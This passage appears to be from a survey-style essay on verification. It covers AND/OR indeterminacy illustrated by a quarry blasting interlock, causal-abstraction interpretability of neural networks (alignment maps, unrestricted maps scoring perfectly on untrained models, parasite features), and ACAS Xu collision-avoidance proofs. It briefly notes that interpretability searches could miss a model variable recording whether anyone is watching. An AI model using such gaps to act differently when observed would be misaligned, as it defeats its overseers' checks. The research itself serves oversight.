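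| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate is an AND gate if high means 1 and an OR gate if low means 1. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example around 1950. Engineers now conventionally assign 1 to the high range, but *Computation in Context* notes that some early electronic computers used the reverse.

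Strong conditionals do not favor either reading, because both imply the same output voltage for every possible pair of input voltages. In the earlier count of transition tables, machines that differed only in their state names counted as one machine, but here renaming the states turns AND into OR. This matters once "1" is supposed to mean something, such as "open the valve".

Some functions, called self-dual, stay the same when 1 and 0 are swapped in every input and output. NOT and a majority vote among three sensors are examples. Fresco and colleagues point out that self-dual functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Of the 2^(2^n) functions with n inputs, only 2^(2^(n−1)) are self-dual, which is 1 in 4 for two inputs, 1 in 16 for three and 1 in 65,536 for five. The self-dual functions with two inputs each ignore one of the inputs.

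The problem also affects circuits whose signals vary continuously. Suppose a circuit receives 1 V and 2 V and outputs 3 V. If the voltages stand for numbers, the circuit has added 1 and 2. If they stand for base-10 logarithms, it has multiplied 10 by 100 to get 1,000. A proof that the output never exceeds 5 V therefore shows that the result never exceeds 5 under the first interpretation and 100,000 under the second.

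### A device with three voltage ranges

Agreeing that 1 always means the higher voltage does not remove the indeterminacy. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a device that distinguishes three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 V), middle (2.5–5 V) and high (5–10 V). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. An engineer who wants two values can group the middle range with either the low one or the high one.

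| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
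| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The fourth column is the table for AND, with some rows repeated, and the fifth is the table for OR. Both descriptions are true of the device at the same time. In both, each value corresponds to an unbroken range of voltages, unlike the rock's contrived state "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇".

The causal requirements exclude some groupings. Suppose we group low and high together as one value and treat the middle range as the other. Two low inputs then give an output in the low-high group, while one low and one high input give an output in the middle. The two pairs of inputs are the same under this grouping, but their outputs fall in different groups, so no table of 1s and 0s describes the device under this grouping.

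Shagrir builds larger machines from such parts. Another of his devices outputs the high range if both inputs are high, the low range if at least one is low, and the middle range otherwise, which makes it an AND gate under either grouping. A chain of four devices that alternates the two kinds, starting with this one, performs AND-AND-AND-AND under one grouping and AND-OR-AND-OR under the other. Shagrir infers, without a general proof, that complex machines could implement two different automata with the same number of gates.

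### A two-key interlock

Suppose a quarry sets off its blasting charges electrically. One supervisor turns a key after checking that no workers remain in the blast area, and another turns a key after closing the road. The charges must fire only when both supervisors have turned their keys. Each key switch sends 8 V when turned and 1 V otherwise. Shagrir's three-range device combines the two signals, and a firing unit sets off the charges when the device's output voltage exceeds a threshold.

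An engineer labels any output above 5 V as FIRE and any other output as HOLD. Checking all four combinations of key positions proves that the output is FIRE only when both keys are turned.

| Key 1 | Key 2 | Output | Model state | Unit with 5 V threshold | Unit with 2.5 V threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | low | HOLD | nothing | nothing |
| off | turned | middle | HOLD | nothing | charges fire |
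| turned | off | middle | HOLD | nothing | charges fire |
| turned | turned | high | FIRE | charges fire | charges fire |

The theorem is true whichever firing unit the quarry installs. It supports the claim that one supervisor cannot fire the charges alone if the unit is the 5 V one, but that claim is false with the 2.5 V unit. The simulation condition still holds in that case, because the model has a match for everything the device does, but harm coverage fails because the real state in which one key has set off the charges maps to HOLD. The result is misleading, but it is not vacuous, because a device that sent 8 V after one key would have failed the proof.

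If the engineer had encoded everything above 2.5 V as FIRE, the proof would have failed for the case where one key is turned. That counterexample is a real accident for the 2.5 V unit but a false alarm for the 5 V unit.

The same thing can happen with the ordinary two-range gate. Suppose turning a key sends the low voltage, and the firing unit fires when the gate's output is low. The output is low whenever at least one input is low, so turning either key alone fires the charges. A proof that the gate "computes AND" is correct under the usual convention, but it doesn't apply to this wiring.

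Standard practice in digital electronics offers some protection. Engineers design circuits with two stable states and, as *Computation in Context* describes, leave voltages outside the ranges for those states unlabeled. If the quarry's engineer left the range from 2.5 to 5 V unlabeled instead of assigning it to HOLD, the model would have no state for the output after one key, and the simulation condition would fail. Anyone with a voltmeter could then discover the problem that the HOLD label hides.

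### Answers that look only at the device

Philosophers have tried to single out one description because they want "this brain computes that function" to state a fact about the brain. Some think the system's internal properties determine which description is correct. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the view that, given the laws of nature, a system's physical structure determines its computational structure, regardless of its environment or its role in a larger system. In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst also tries to identify computations without asking what their states represent.

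Fresco and colleagues report that Dewhurst relies on physical properties such as the particular input and output voltages. They object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical AND gates if one works at 0–10 V and the other at 50–100 V. Dewhurst's proposal also implies that some AND gates and OR gates compute the same function.

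AND and OR both follow from the full three-valued function of Shagrir's device, and Shagrir accepts that this function is a deeper description of the device. But he thinks it would be ad hoc for a theory of mind to count only the deepest description as what a system really computes, because a person would then lose her mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

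These objections matter less in verification, where nobody needs the electrical interlock to share a function with a hydraulic one. Following Dewhurst's approach, the engineer would write the certificate in volts, which leaves no doubt about what "1" means. But the voltage table is the same for both firing units, so it does not show whether the quarry is safe.

### Purposes, meanings and perspectives

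Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account identifies a computing system partly by what it is for. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, defends a version in which a physical system computes only if computing is its function, or what it is supposed to do. The computation must also be independent of the medium, depending on how the parts can vary and not on what they are made of. An artifact's functions may depend on what its designers and users intended, but there are facts about those intentions.

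One advantage of this account is that it allows for miscomputation. A faulty word processor that displays "s" when someone presses "a" has computed something other than what it should have. Coelho Mollo acknowledges that the account is vulnerable if nobody can produce an objective theory of functions, which is harder to do for brains than for artifacts.

The designers' intentions are a good source for the property to verify, but the encoding has to follow what the installed equipment does. A verifier who read the design documents would learn that the interlock is supposed to compute AND, so a detonation after one key is a malfunction. That would help an accident inquiry, but the 2.5 V unit responds to 4 V whatever the designers intended.

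Semantic accounts hold that what the voltages represent determines which function the system computes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a comment on Frances Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Shagrir imagines a gate that controls a robot's arm. In one setup, high voltages represent pressure on the left or right side of the grasping surface, and the OR function explains the movement. In another, low voltages represent the pressure, and AND explains it. Because the gate is the same in both, Shagrir attributes the difference to something outside it, the content of the signals. He adds that some mechanists, including Anderson and Piccinini in 2024, do not count the assignment of 1 and 0 as part of the computation. This does not settle the separate choice of how to group the voltages.

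Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the outside facts are causal, and that nobody needs to know what represents what. She argues that once the gate's behavior is specified for all input voltages, nothing about its computational description is indeterminate. Fresco and colleagues have another worry, that semantic accounts presuppose a theory of representation when philosophers do not agree on one.

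The interlock example supports Egan's advice, whichever theory of computation is right. Even if everyone at the quarry takes 4 V to mean "hold" and the manual defines it that way, a unit with a 2.5 V threshold will still set off the charges. A defender of the semantic account could reply that the signal's content depends on what the unit does with it, but then the verifier still has to measure the unit.

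Perspectivalists think that what a system computes depends partly on the explanatory perspective taken toward it. Schweizer says that designed hardware performs "genuine computations" from the "top-down perspective" of its builders. Coelho Mollo distinguishes thin perspectives, which need only one person's interest, from thick ones, which include a community's theories, methods and standards. From a thin perspective, someone can treat a lamp as computing the identity function. Coelho Mollo argues that every version of perspectivalism either turns out not to depend on perspectives or gives an implausible account of computation.

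Curtis-Trudel similarly proposes that a system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme. A certificate should therefore state the scheme, as in "AND, where 1 means above 5 V", because "AND" alone is ambiguous. But a unit that a quarry buys elsewhere can still behave differently from what the manufacturer's thick, well-established perspective describes.

*Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) argues that a system implements a computation by resembling a blueprint, which may include physical and representational features as well as a pattern of inputs and outputs. The simplest measure of resemblance counts the features that the blueprint and the system share, then subtracts the number that only one of them has. The paper leaves open which features to count and how much resemblance is enough.

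On this account, the verifier would compare the whole installation with the blueprint, including the firing unit's threshold. But the score itself is no use for safety. Suppose the blueprint lists ten features and the quarry's installation has nine of them, but its threshold is 2.5 V instead of the specified 5 V. The score is 9 − 1 − 1 = 7 out of 10, and a wrong paint color would lower it by the same amount. The paper allows different weights for different classes of features, but someone would have to know which differences are dangerous before choosing the weights.

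Sprevak tentatively proposes pluralism, the view that no single account of implementation has to serve every purpose. *Computation in Context* similarly treats causal and representational descriptions as suited to different explanatory tasks, and accepts that people working in different contexts may occasionally talk past each other. Pluralism fits the interlock best, since AND and OR are both correct descriptions of it. But pluralism doesn't determine which description belongs in a safety proof, and a quarry could end up with the wrong firing unit if people talk past each other.

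### Does the consumer settle it?

A natural suggestion is that a circuit computes whatever its consumer uses it to compute, where a consumer is any component that responds to the circuit's output. Fresco and colleagues similarly recommend that a neuroscientist who thinks a group of neurons computes AND, and not OR, look beyond the neurons' immediate inputs and outputs, for example at neighboring structures.

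The suggestion works for the interlock as described, because it has one consumer with one threshold for firing the charges. The engineer can disconnect the charges, raise the voltage slowly and note the voltage at which the unit triggers. If it triggers only above 5 V, the proof should use the AND description.

Using the consumer's response to determine which function the circuit computes works less well when the consumer has more than two responses. Shagrir considers a device whose low output leaves an arm still, while any higher output moves it. This seems to show that the device computes OR. But in another system, the middle output might move the arm only slightly, and then someone must decide whether to group slight movements with larger ones, just as they had to decide how to group the voltages.

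Suppose, similarly, that at middle voltages the firing unit sets off only the first row of charges. The device computes AND if "fire" means that all the rows explode, and OR if it means that any row does. Shagrir notes that computer scientists can appeal to purposes to make such choices. The quarry's purpose is to keep people from being killed, and one row can kill a worker in the blast area, so the engineer must follow the signal past the firing unit to the explosion and count one row as FIRE.

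A circuit can also have several consumers. Suppose the output also drives a siren with a 2.5 V threshold, which must sound as soon as either supervisor turns a key. The circuit now serves as an AND gate for a 5 V firing unit and an OR gate for the siren. The engineer needs a separate property for each and has no reason to choose between them. Suppose a recorder with a 5 V threshold is a third consumer. If a mechanic later replaces the firing unit with the 2.5 V model, one key can set off the charges while the recorder shows no firing signal, and investigators who trust the recorder will look for the fault in the wrong place.

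To be cautious, the engineer could encode as FIRE any voltage to which some consumer responds. With the siren connected, the proof then fails even for the 5 V firing unit, because the model uses the same label for sounding the siren and setting off an explosion. If another component responds to low voltages, such as a barrier that opens when the signal drops, every possible output triggers something, so the model labels them all FIRE.

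A manufacturer may certify the device before any quarry has chosen a firing unit, so there is no threshold to measure yet. The manufacturer can still prove that the output exceeds 5 V only when both inputs do, and require buyers to connect only firing units that stay inactive at or below 5 V. This requirement is an assumption about the environment, which the quarry can test at installation and should test again whenever someone replaces the unit.

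Without that requirement, the manufacturer can claim only that the charges never fire unless at least one key is turned, which holds at either threshold. Fresco and colleagues make a similar point about explanations: saying that neurons compute "either AND or OR" still predicts their behavior, but is less informative than naming one of the two. The weaker property is not enough for the quarry, because it allows one supervisor to fire the charges before the other has closed the road.

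## Neural networks that can be mapped to any algorithm

The quarry's engineer can test every combination of key positions because there are only four. Nobody can test every input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 fragments, and a hospital assistant that refused every improper request in testing might still grant one that nobody tried. Knowing how the assistant arrives at its refusals could help. If the network determines whether a recipient belongs to the care team and refuses whenever they don't, people have reason to expect it to refuse for recipients outside the team who never appeared in a test. This is the best reason to verify a network's internal states as well as its outputs. It is also practical, because researchers can read and overwrite every number inside a neural network.

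Such a claim needs an encoding from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce, to variables such as "the recipient is on the care team". Researchers often test these encodings with causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some encoding, changing a variable in the algorithm leads to the same output as making the corresponding change in the network.

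### Swapping values between two runs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds beside two identical smiling faces, and also for two different shapes beside two different faces. It is "no" for two diamonds beside two different faces.

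A small circuit can do this with XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The inputs A₁ to A₄ are each 0 or 1. One gate computes B₁ from A₁ and A₂, another computes B₂ from A₃ and A₄, and a third computes the answer C from B₁ and B₂.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small neural network for the same task. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. Let a be the sum of the first two neurons and b the sum of the last two. The rest of the network computes y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). When each input is 0 or 1, y is 0 if a = b and 0.01 otherwise. In the encoding, B₁ is 1 if the first two neurons are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and C is 1 if y is 0.

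An interchange intervention tests this encoding. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the activations of the neurons that stand for one variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. The researcher then makes the same swap in the circuit and compares the outputs.

| Run | Inputs | First hidden layer | B₁ | B₂ | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
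| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base with B₁ from source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit also outputs 1 when B₁ and B₂ are both 0, so this swap succeeds. Both ordinary runs gave 0, so the network could not have produced the 1 by repeating either answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's, is 100% here.

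### Alignment maps

Training rarely produces a network this tidy, because information about one variable is usually spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, apply the inverse function, and let the network continue. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments on a network trained for the task with the pairs. No grouping of its neurons matched B₁ and B₂, but rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal them. Those experiments used distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

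However, an invertible map can do part of the computing itself. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit in which D₁ is the XNOR of A₁ and A₂. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on the output. The map to new coordinates B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂) is invertible, since D₂ = XNOR(B₁, B₂).

On the base input from the table, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. Replacing B₁ with the source's 0 and translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = XNOR(0, 0) = 1. The output becomes 1, as the original circuit predicts, and every other swap succeeds too. But the XNOR gate that combined the swapped values was in the map, and D₁ still does nothing in the circuit itself.

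### Why an unrestricted map always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible for almost any network. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would make the network choose it without a tie.
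4. The network is wide and deep enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map. The result covers swaps of values that arise from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers make in practice.

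Constructing the map starts with the activation patterns that occur without a swap in the layer concerned. There are only countably many of these patterns but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give no two patterns the same number in any coordinate. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the whole pattern and find the value of any variable in the algorithm.

A swap combines coordinates from different runs, usually into a list that no single input would produce. The copied coordinates identify the source and the rest identify the base, so together they determine what the algorithm would output after the same swap. The inverse map needs only to send this list to activations that make the network give that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and Sutter and colleagues show that there are uncountably many of them. Since there are only countably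 many swapped lists, each can have its own activations, so the map can work like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers and remain invertible.

Chalmers had ruled out a similar trick for machines with parts, because regions that each record the whole history would soon need to be larger than the universe. But a real number has unlimited digits, so a single neuron in an idealized network can hold the entire record. Real computers store numbers with limited precision (a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values), so the theorem does not show that anyone could build such a map for a network in use. Sutter and colleagues also note that the theorem does not guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs, so they ran experiments to test this.

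### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The larger experiment used indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network as the alignment map.

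Interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for randomly initialized models of every size, although these models could not do the task. The algorithm could also be aligned with the fully trained 31-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task, though less accurately than before training. Models that cannot do the task violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not explain their scores. The scores are probably high because accuracy counts only outputs after a swap, and the trained map can steer these outputs even if the network gives wrong answers without a swap.

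The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. Eight-layer maps were nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

The other main experiment used the task with two pairs. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the networks had three layers of 16 neurons. In trained networks, linear maps scored much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which could suggest that the network had finished using B₁ and B₂ by then. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. In randomly initialized networks, the most complex maps scored over 80%.

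For one algorithm, which copies the first object into its internal variable and does all the comparing afterwards, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map. The information was apparently available, since 1,280,000 sampled inputs all produced different activations. When trained on 1,000 examples, the map reached over 99% accuracy on them, but when trained on 1,280,000 it never exceeded 55%. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was probably too small to represent the function the proof requires. For the other algorithms, ordinary training found maps that also worked on held-out examples, so Geiger and colleagues' remark that the maps in these experiments were strikingly hard to find fits only the copying algorithm.

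A high score from an unrestricted map is therefore almost meaningless, because the network could score well whether or not it had learned anything.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a minimal notion of implementation that allows any invertible map. In their view, causally explaining an output means knowing what would change it, and even a contrived map gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. For example, someone can use the map to get the output that would follow from B₁ = 0.

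They deny that every implementation in this sense explains the network's behavior. People usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they have not observed, or after more training, rather than just understand a fixed list of inputs and outputs. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces because she judges each pair and then compares the judgments, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. The explanation supports that prediction only if she handles arrows with the same process she used for faces. A map unrelated to how the system works gives no reason to expect that new inputs will go through the same process.

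Some evidence suggests that better maps do predict behavior. In a 2025 study cited by Geiger and colleagues, Jing Huang and others used only linear maps. They found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model helped predict how the model would handle variants of a task, such as checking whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira.

This reply leaves out what matters most for verification, which is how the network behaves on untested inputs. Learning about those inputs was the reason for looking inside the network, and the minimal notion does not cover them. A network can implement a harm check in the minimal sense and still help with the next harmful request.

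### Three ways to restrict the map

Many researchers allow only linear maps because they hypothesize that networks store information linearly. This restriction excludes the lookup tables in the proof. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps also tracked the model's own performance more closely than complex maps did. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them toward the hypothesis, but that they cannot formalize the intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have partly learned the task.

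A linear restriction can also miss variables. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store the symbols non-linearly, although in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. If developers miss a real harm check, they lose some evidence. The error is more dangerous if they want to show that a variable is absent, such as one that records whether anyone is watching, because the search would miss a non-linear version of it.

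Another option is to allow complex maps and report how complex they had to be. The Pythia results support this, since simple maps worked only after the network had learned the task. But researchers would still have to choose how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy. They faced the same choice with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. They proposed several measures, including limits on a probe's capacity to memorize and the length of its shortest description, but did not agree on one.

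Engineers who test the map on new inputs don't have to choose its form in advance. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the "Juana" task, the non-linear map failed. The same kind of map had passed when the names overlapped, so the result depends on how new the test inputs are. An engineer who splits the data at random could approve a map that would fail if the data were split by name.

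### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also mislead, even on held-out data. A parasite feature links two activation directions that the network does not connect. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and moving along the other changes the output.

The algebra explains how a linear map can link them. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, swapping one coordinate changes h_b to

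h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, r is the direction the map reads, and w is the direction it writes. In a rotation, r and w are the same. Other invertible linear maps can read one direction and write another.

Suppose g is −1 when a sentence is about a man and 1 when it is about a woman, and the verb is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n is −1 for both. Suppose also that a map replaces the coordinates g and n with g and n − g. The sentence about the man then has coordinates −1 and 0. Copying g from the woman's sentence changes them to 1 and 0, which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Only the map connects gender to the verb, but the swap makes it look as if the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

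Sutter and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1b with sentences such as "The woman next to the counter", training on 400 pairs and testing on 50 others. Their map was a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on only two coordinates. It made gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, an algorithm English speakers don't follow. In Qwen2-1.5b, swaps at the best layer made the intended verb form about 17 times more probable relative to the other, compared with about 8 times for a pure rotation.

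A second task tested a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed in a 2025 benchmark, that Llama 3.1 8B uses a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. The model answers 99.1% of these additions correctly. If it uses such a variable, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did, and it worked on held-out sums.

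Two checks suggest that the network does not normally use this feature to add. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, accuracy on addition fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the small drop is not conclusive. More persuasively, they trained maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, and every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Since the method also works with these incorrect values, its success with the correct value, 10, is weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

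Testing on new words did not help either. In another task, whether a sentence was about food or entertainment controlled whether Llama classified its sentiment as negative or positive. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, and swaps still made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other.

This result does not refute the proposal by Geiger and colleagues, who want explanations to predict what a system does when nobody intervenes. An algorithm that treats food as negative wrongly predicts that the model will call a wonderful dinner negative, and running the model without any swap would expose the error. The carry feature is harder to catch this way, because the proposed algorithm and the model both give the right sums.

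Sutter and colleagues proved that pure rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify a difference between inputs, so the inputs must already lie far apart along the direction that separates them. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations made gender control the verb about as well as more flexible maps did, but the paper does not establish whether those rotations had found parasites. Restricting the map reduces false findings, but no restriction tested so far makes high swap accuracy sufficient evidence by itself.

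### Testing the claim that a network checks for harm

Suppose a developer reports that the hospital assistant's network contains a working check against disclosing charts to outsiders. Without further detail the claim is nearly untestable, because a critic who finds a failure can be told that the check lies in another layer or needs another map. To make it testable, the developer would have to fix the following before seeing the test results:

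1. The exact version of the network, since further training could remove the check, and the layer and coordinates where the check is supposed to be.
2. The input side of the variable: which recipients count as outsiders, in terms that apply to recipients nobody has listed.
3. The output side: what the assistant does for each value, and whether "refuses" refers to its text or to the email it would otherwise send.
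4. The alignment map itself, already fitted, along with the class of maps it came from and the data used to fit it.
5. The test inputs, including kinds absent from the fitting data, such as other hospitals, other languages and recipients identified only by a nickname.
6. The scores that would count as success and as failure, for the claim and for its controls.

As controls based on the experiments, the developer would repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, and again with an absurd algorithm such as "refuse if the patient's surname begins with a vowel". If either scores about as well as the harm check, the harm check's score is not evidence that the network implements it. Removing the coordinates should also make the assistant start sending charts to outsiders. If it still refuses, either something else produces the refusals or the network has compensated for the loss.

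The variable should also predict behavior when nobody intervenes, including mistakes. For a state to represent a property, Geiger and colleagues require that it carry information about the property, that the system use this information, and that the state can be wrong. If the assistant mistakes an outsider for a nurse and sends a chart, the variable it actually uses for the check should have the value "care team" at that moment. If the variable's value is "outsider" when the assistant sends the chart, it may carry the information, but the assistant isn't acting on it.

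Passing all these tests would be good evidence about inputs like those in the sample, but not proof. Even 99.9% accuracy leaves one failure in a thousand, and someone who wants a chart can keep rewording the request until it works.

None of the tests establishes harm coverage either. If the developer's definition puts the patient's employer on the care team, a network can pass every swap and every control and still email the patient's chart to the employer.

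## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about a network and proofs about a flight

Swap tests cover only a sample of a network's inputs. For a small enough network, researchers can prove what it outputs for every input in a region, and the best-known example comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system. It measures the position and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) relative to its own aircraft (the ownship) and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

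The designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 such networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 neurons and receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the two speeds. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

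### What the proofs cover

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. The third concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying toward the ownship. With distance ρ in feet, bearing θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

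The ranges form a box in the five-dimensional space of inputs, and the proof covers every point in the box. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed set of neurons with positive inputs, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check the property. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm considers a neuron's two cases separately only when repeated attempts to adjust the values fail, so it can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. It proved the third property for all 42 networks to which the property applies in just under eight hours.

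| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | Holds for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds for 1 network, fails for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" never has the best score | Holds for 42 networks |
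| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | "Clear of conflict" never has the best score | Holds for 42 networks |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Fails for the 1 network tested |

The other four properties each concern a single network and hold for it. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2, by contrast, was too strict. Katz and colleagues report its failures as acceptable behavior because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away.

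### The case for numerical boxes

Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues wanted proofs because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs. When a property fails, anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated the properties, which therefore draw on expert knowledge.

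Another advantage is that different tools can attempt the same problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools, using shared file formats for networks and properties. ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, with 186 pairs of network and property. Each tool now has 116 seconds per pair, whereas the original runs took between seconds and days. α,β-CROWN won the main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A property about whole flights would be harder to share this way, since everyone would first have to agree on how to model aircraft motion.

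Because the description is exact, one can also calculate that proving property 3 rules out hardly any collisions. Two aircraft in its box approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass each other within 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways. The intruder starts at most 108 feet to one side, so even allowing for the slight angle between their courses, the aircraft pass within 200 feet of each other horizontally. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, one occurs whatever the network advises. If they are still five seconds or more from losing vertical separation, they will have flown past each other by then, as long as both fly straight. Checking property 3 can still reveal that a network failed to learn part of the table.

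Katz and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They left it to future work to verify that following the advisories actually avoids collisions.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

An open-loop property concerns a single run of the network, while a closed-loop property concerns the network and the aircraft together, where each advisory changes the ownship's course and therefore the network's next input. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked the closed-loop question of whether aircraft that start more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, can end up in a near mid-air collision.

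Their model assumes conditions that favor the system. The sensors are perfect. The ownship receives a new advisory every second, follows it exactly and at once, and makes ideal turns. The intruder flies straight, and each aircraft keeps a constant speed. A real system would face worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

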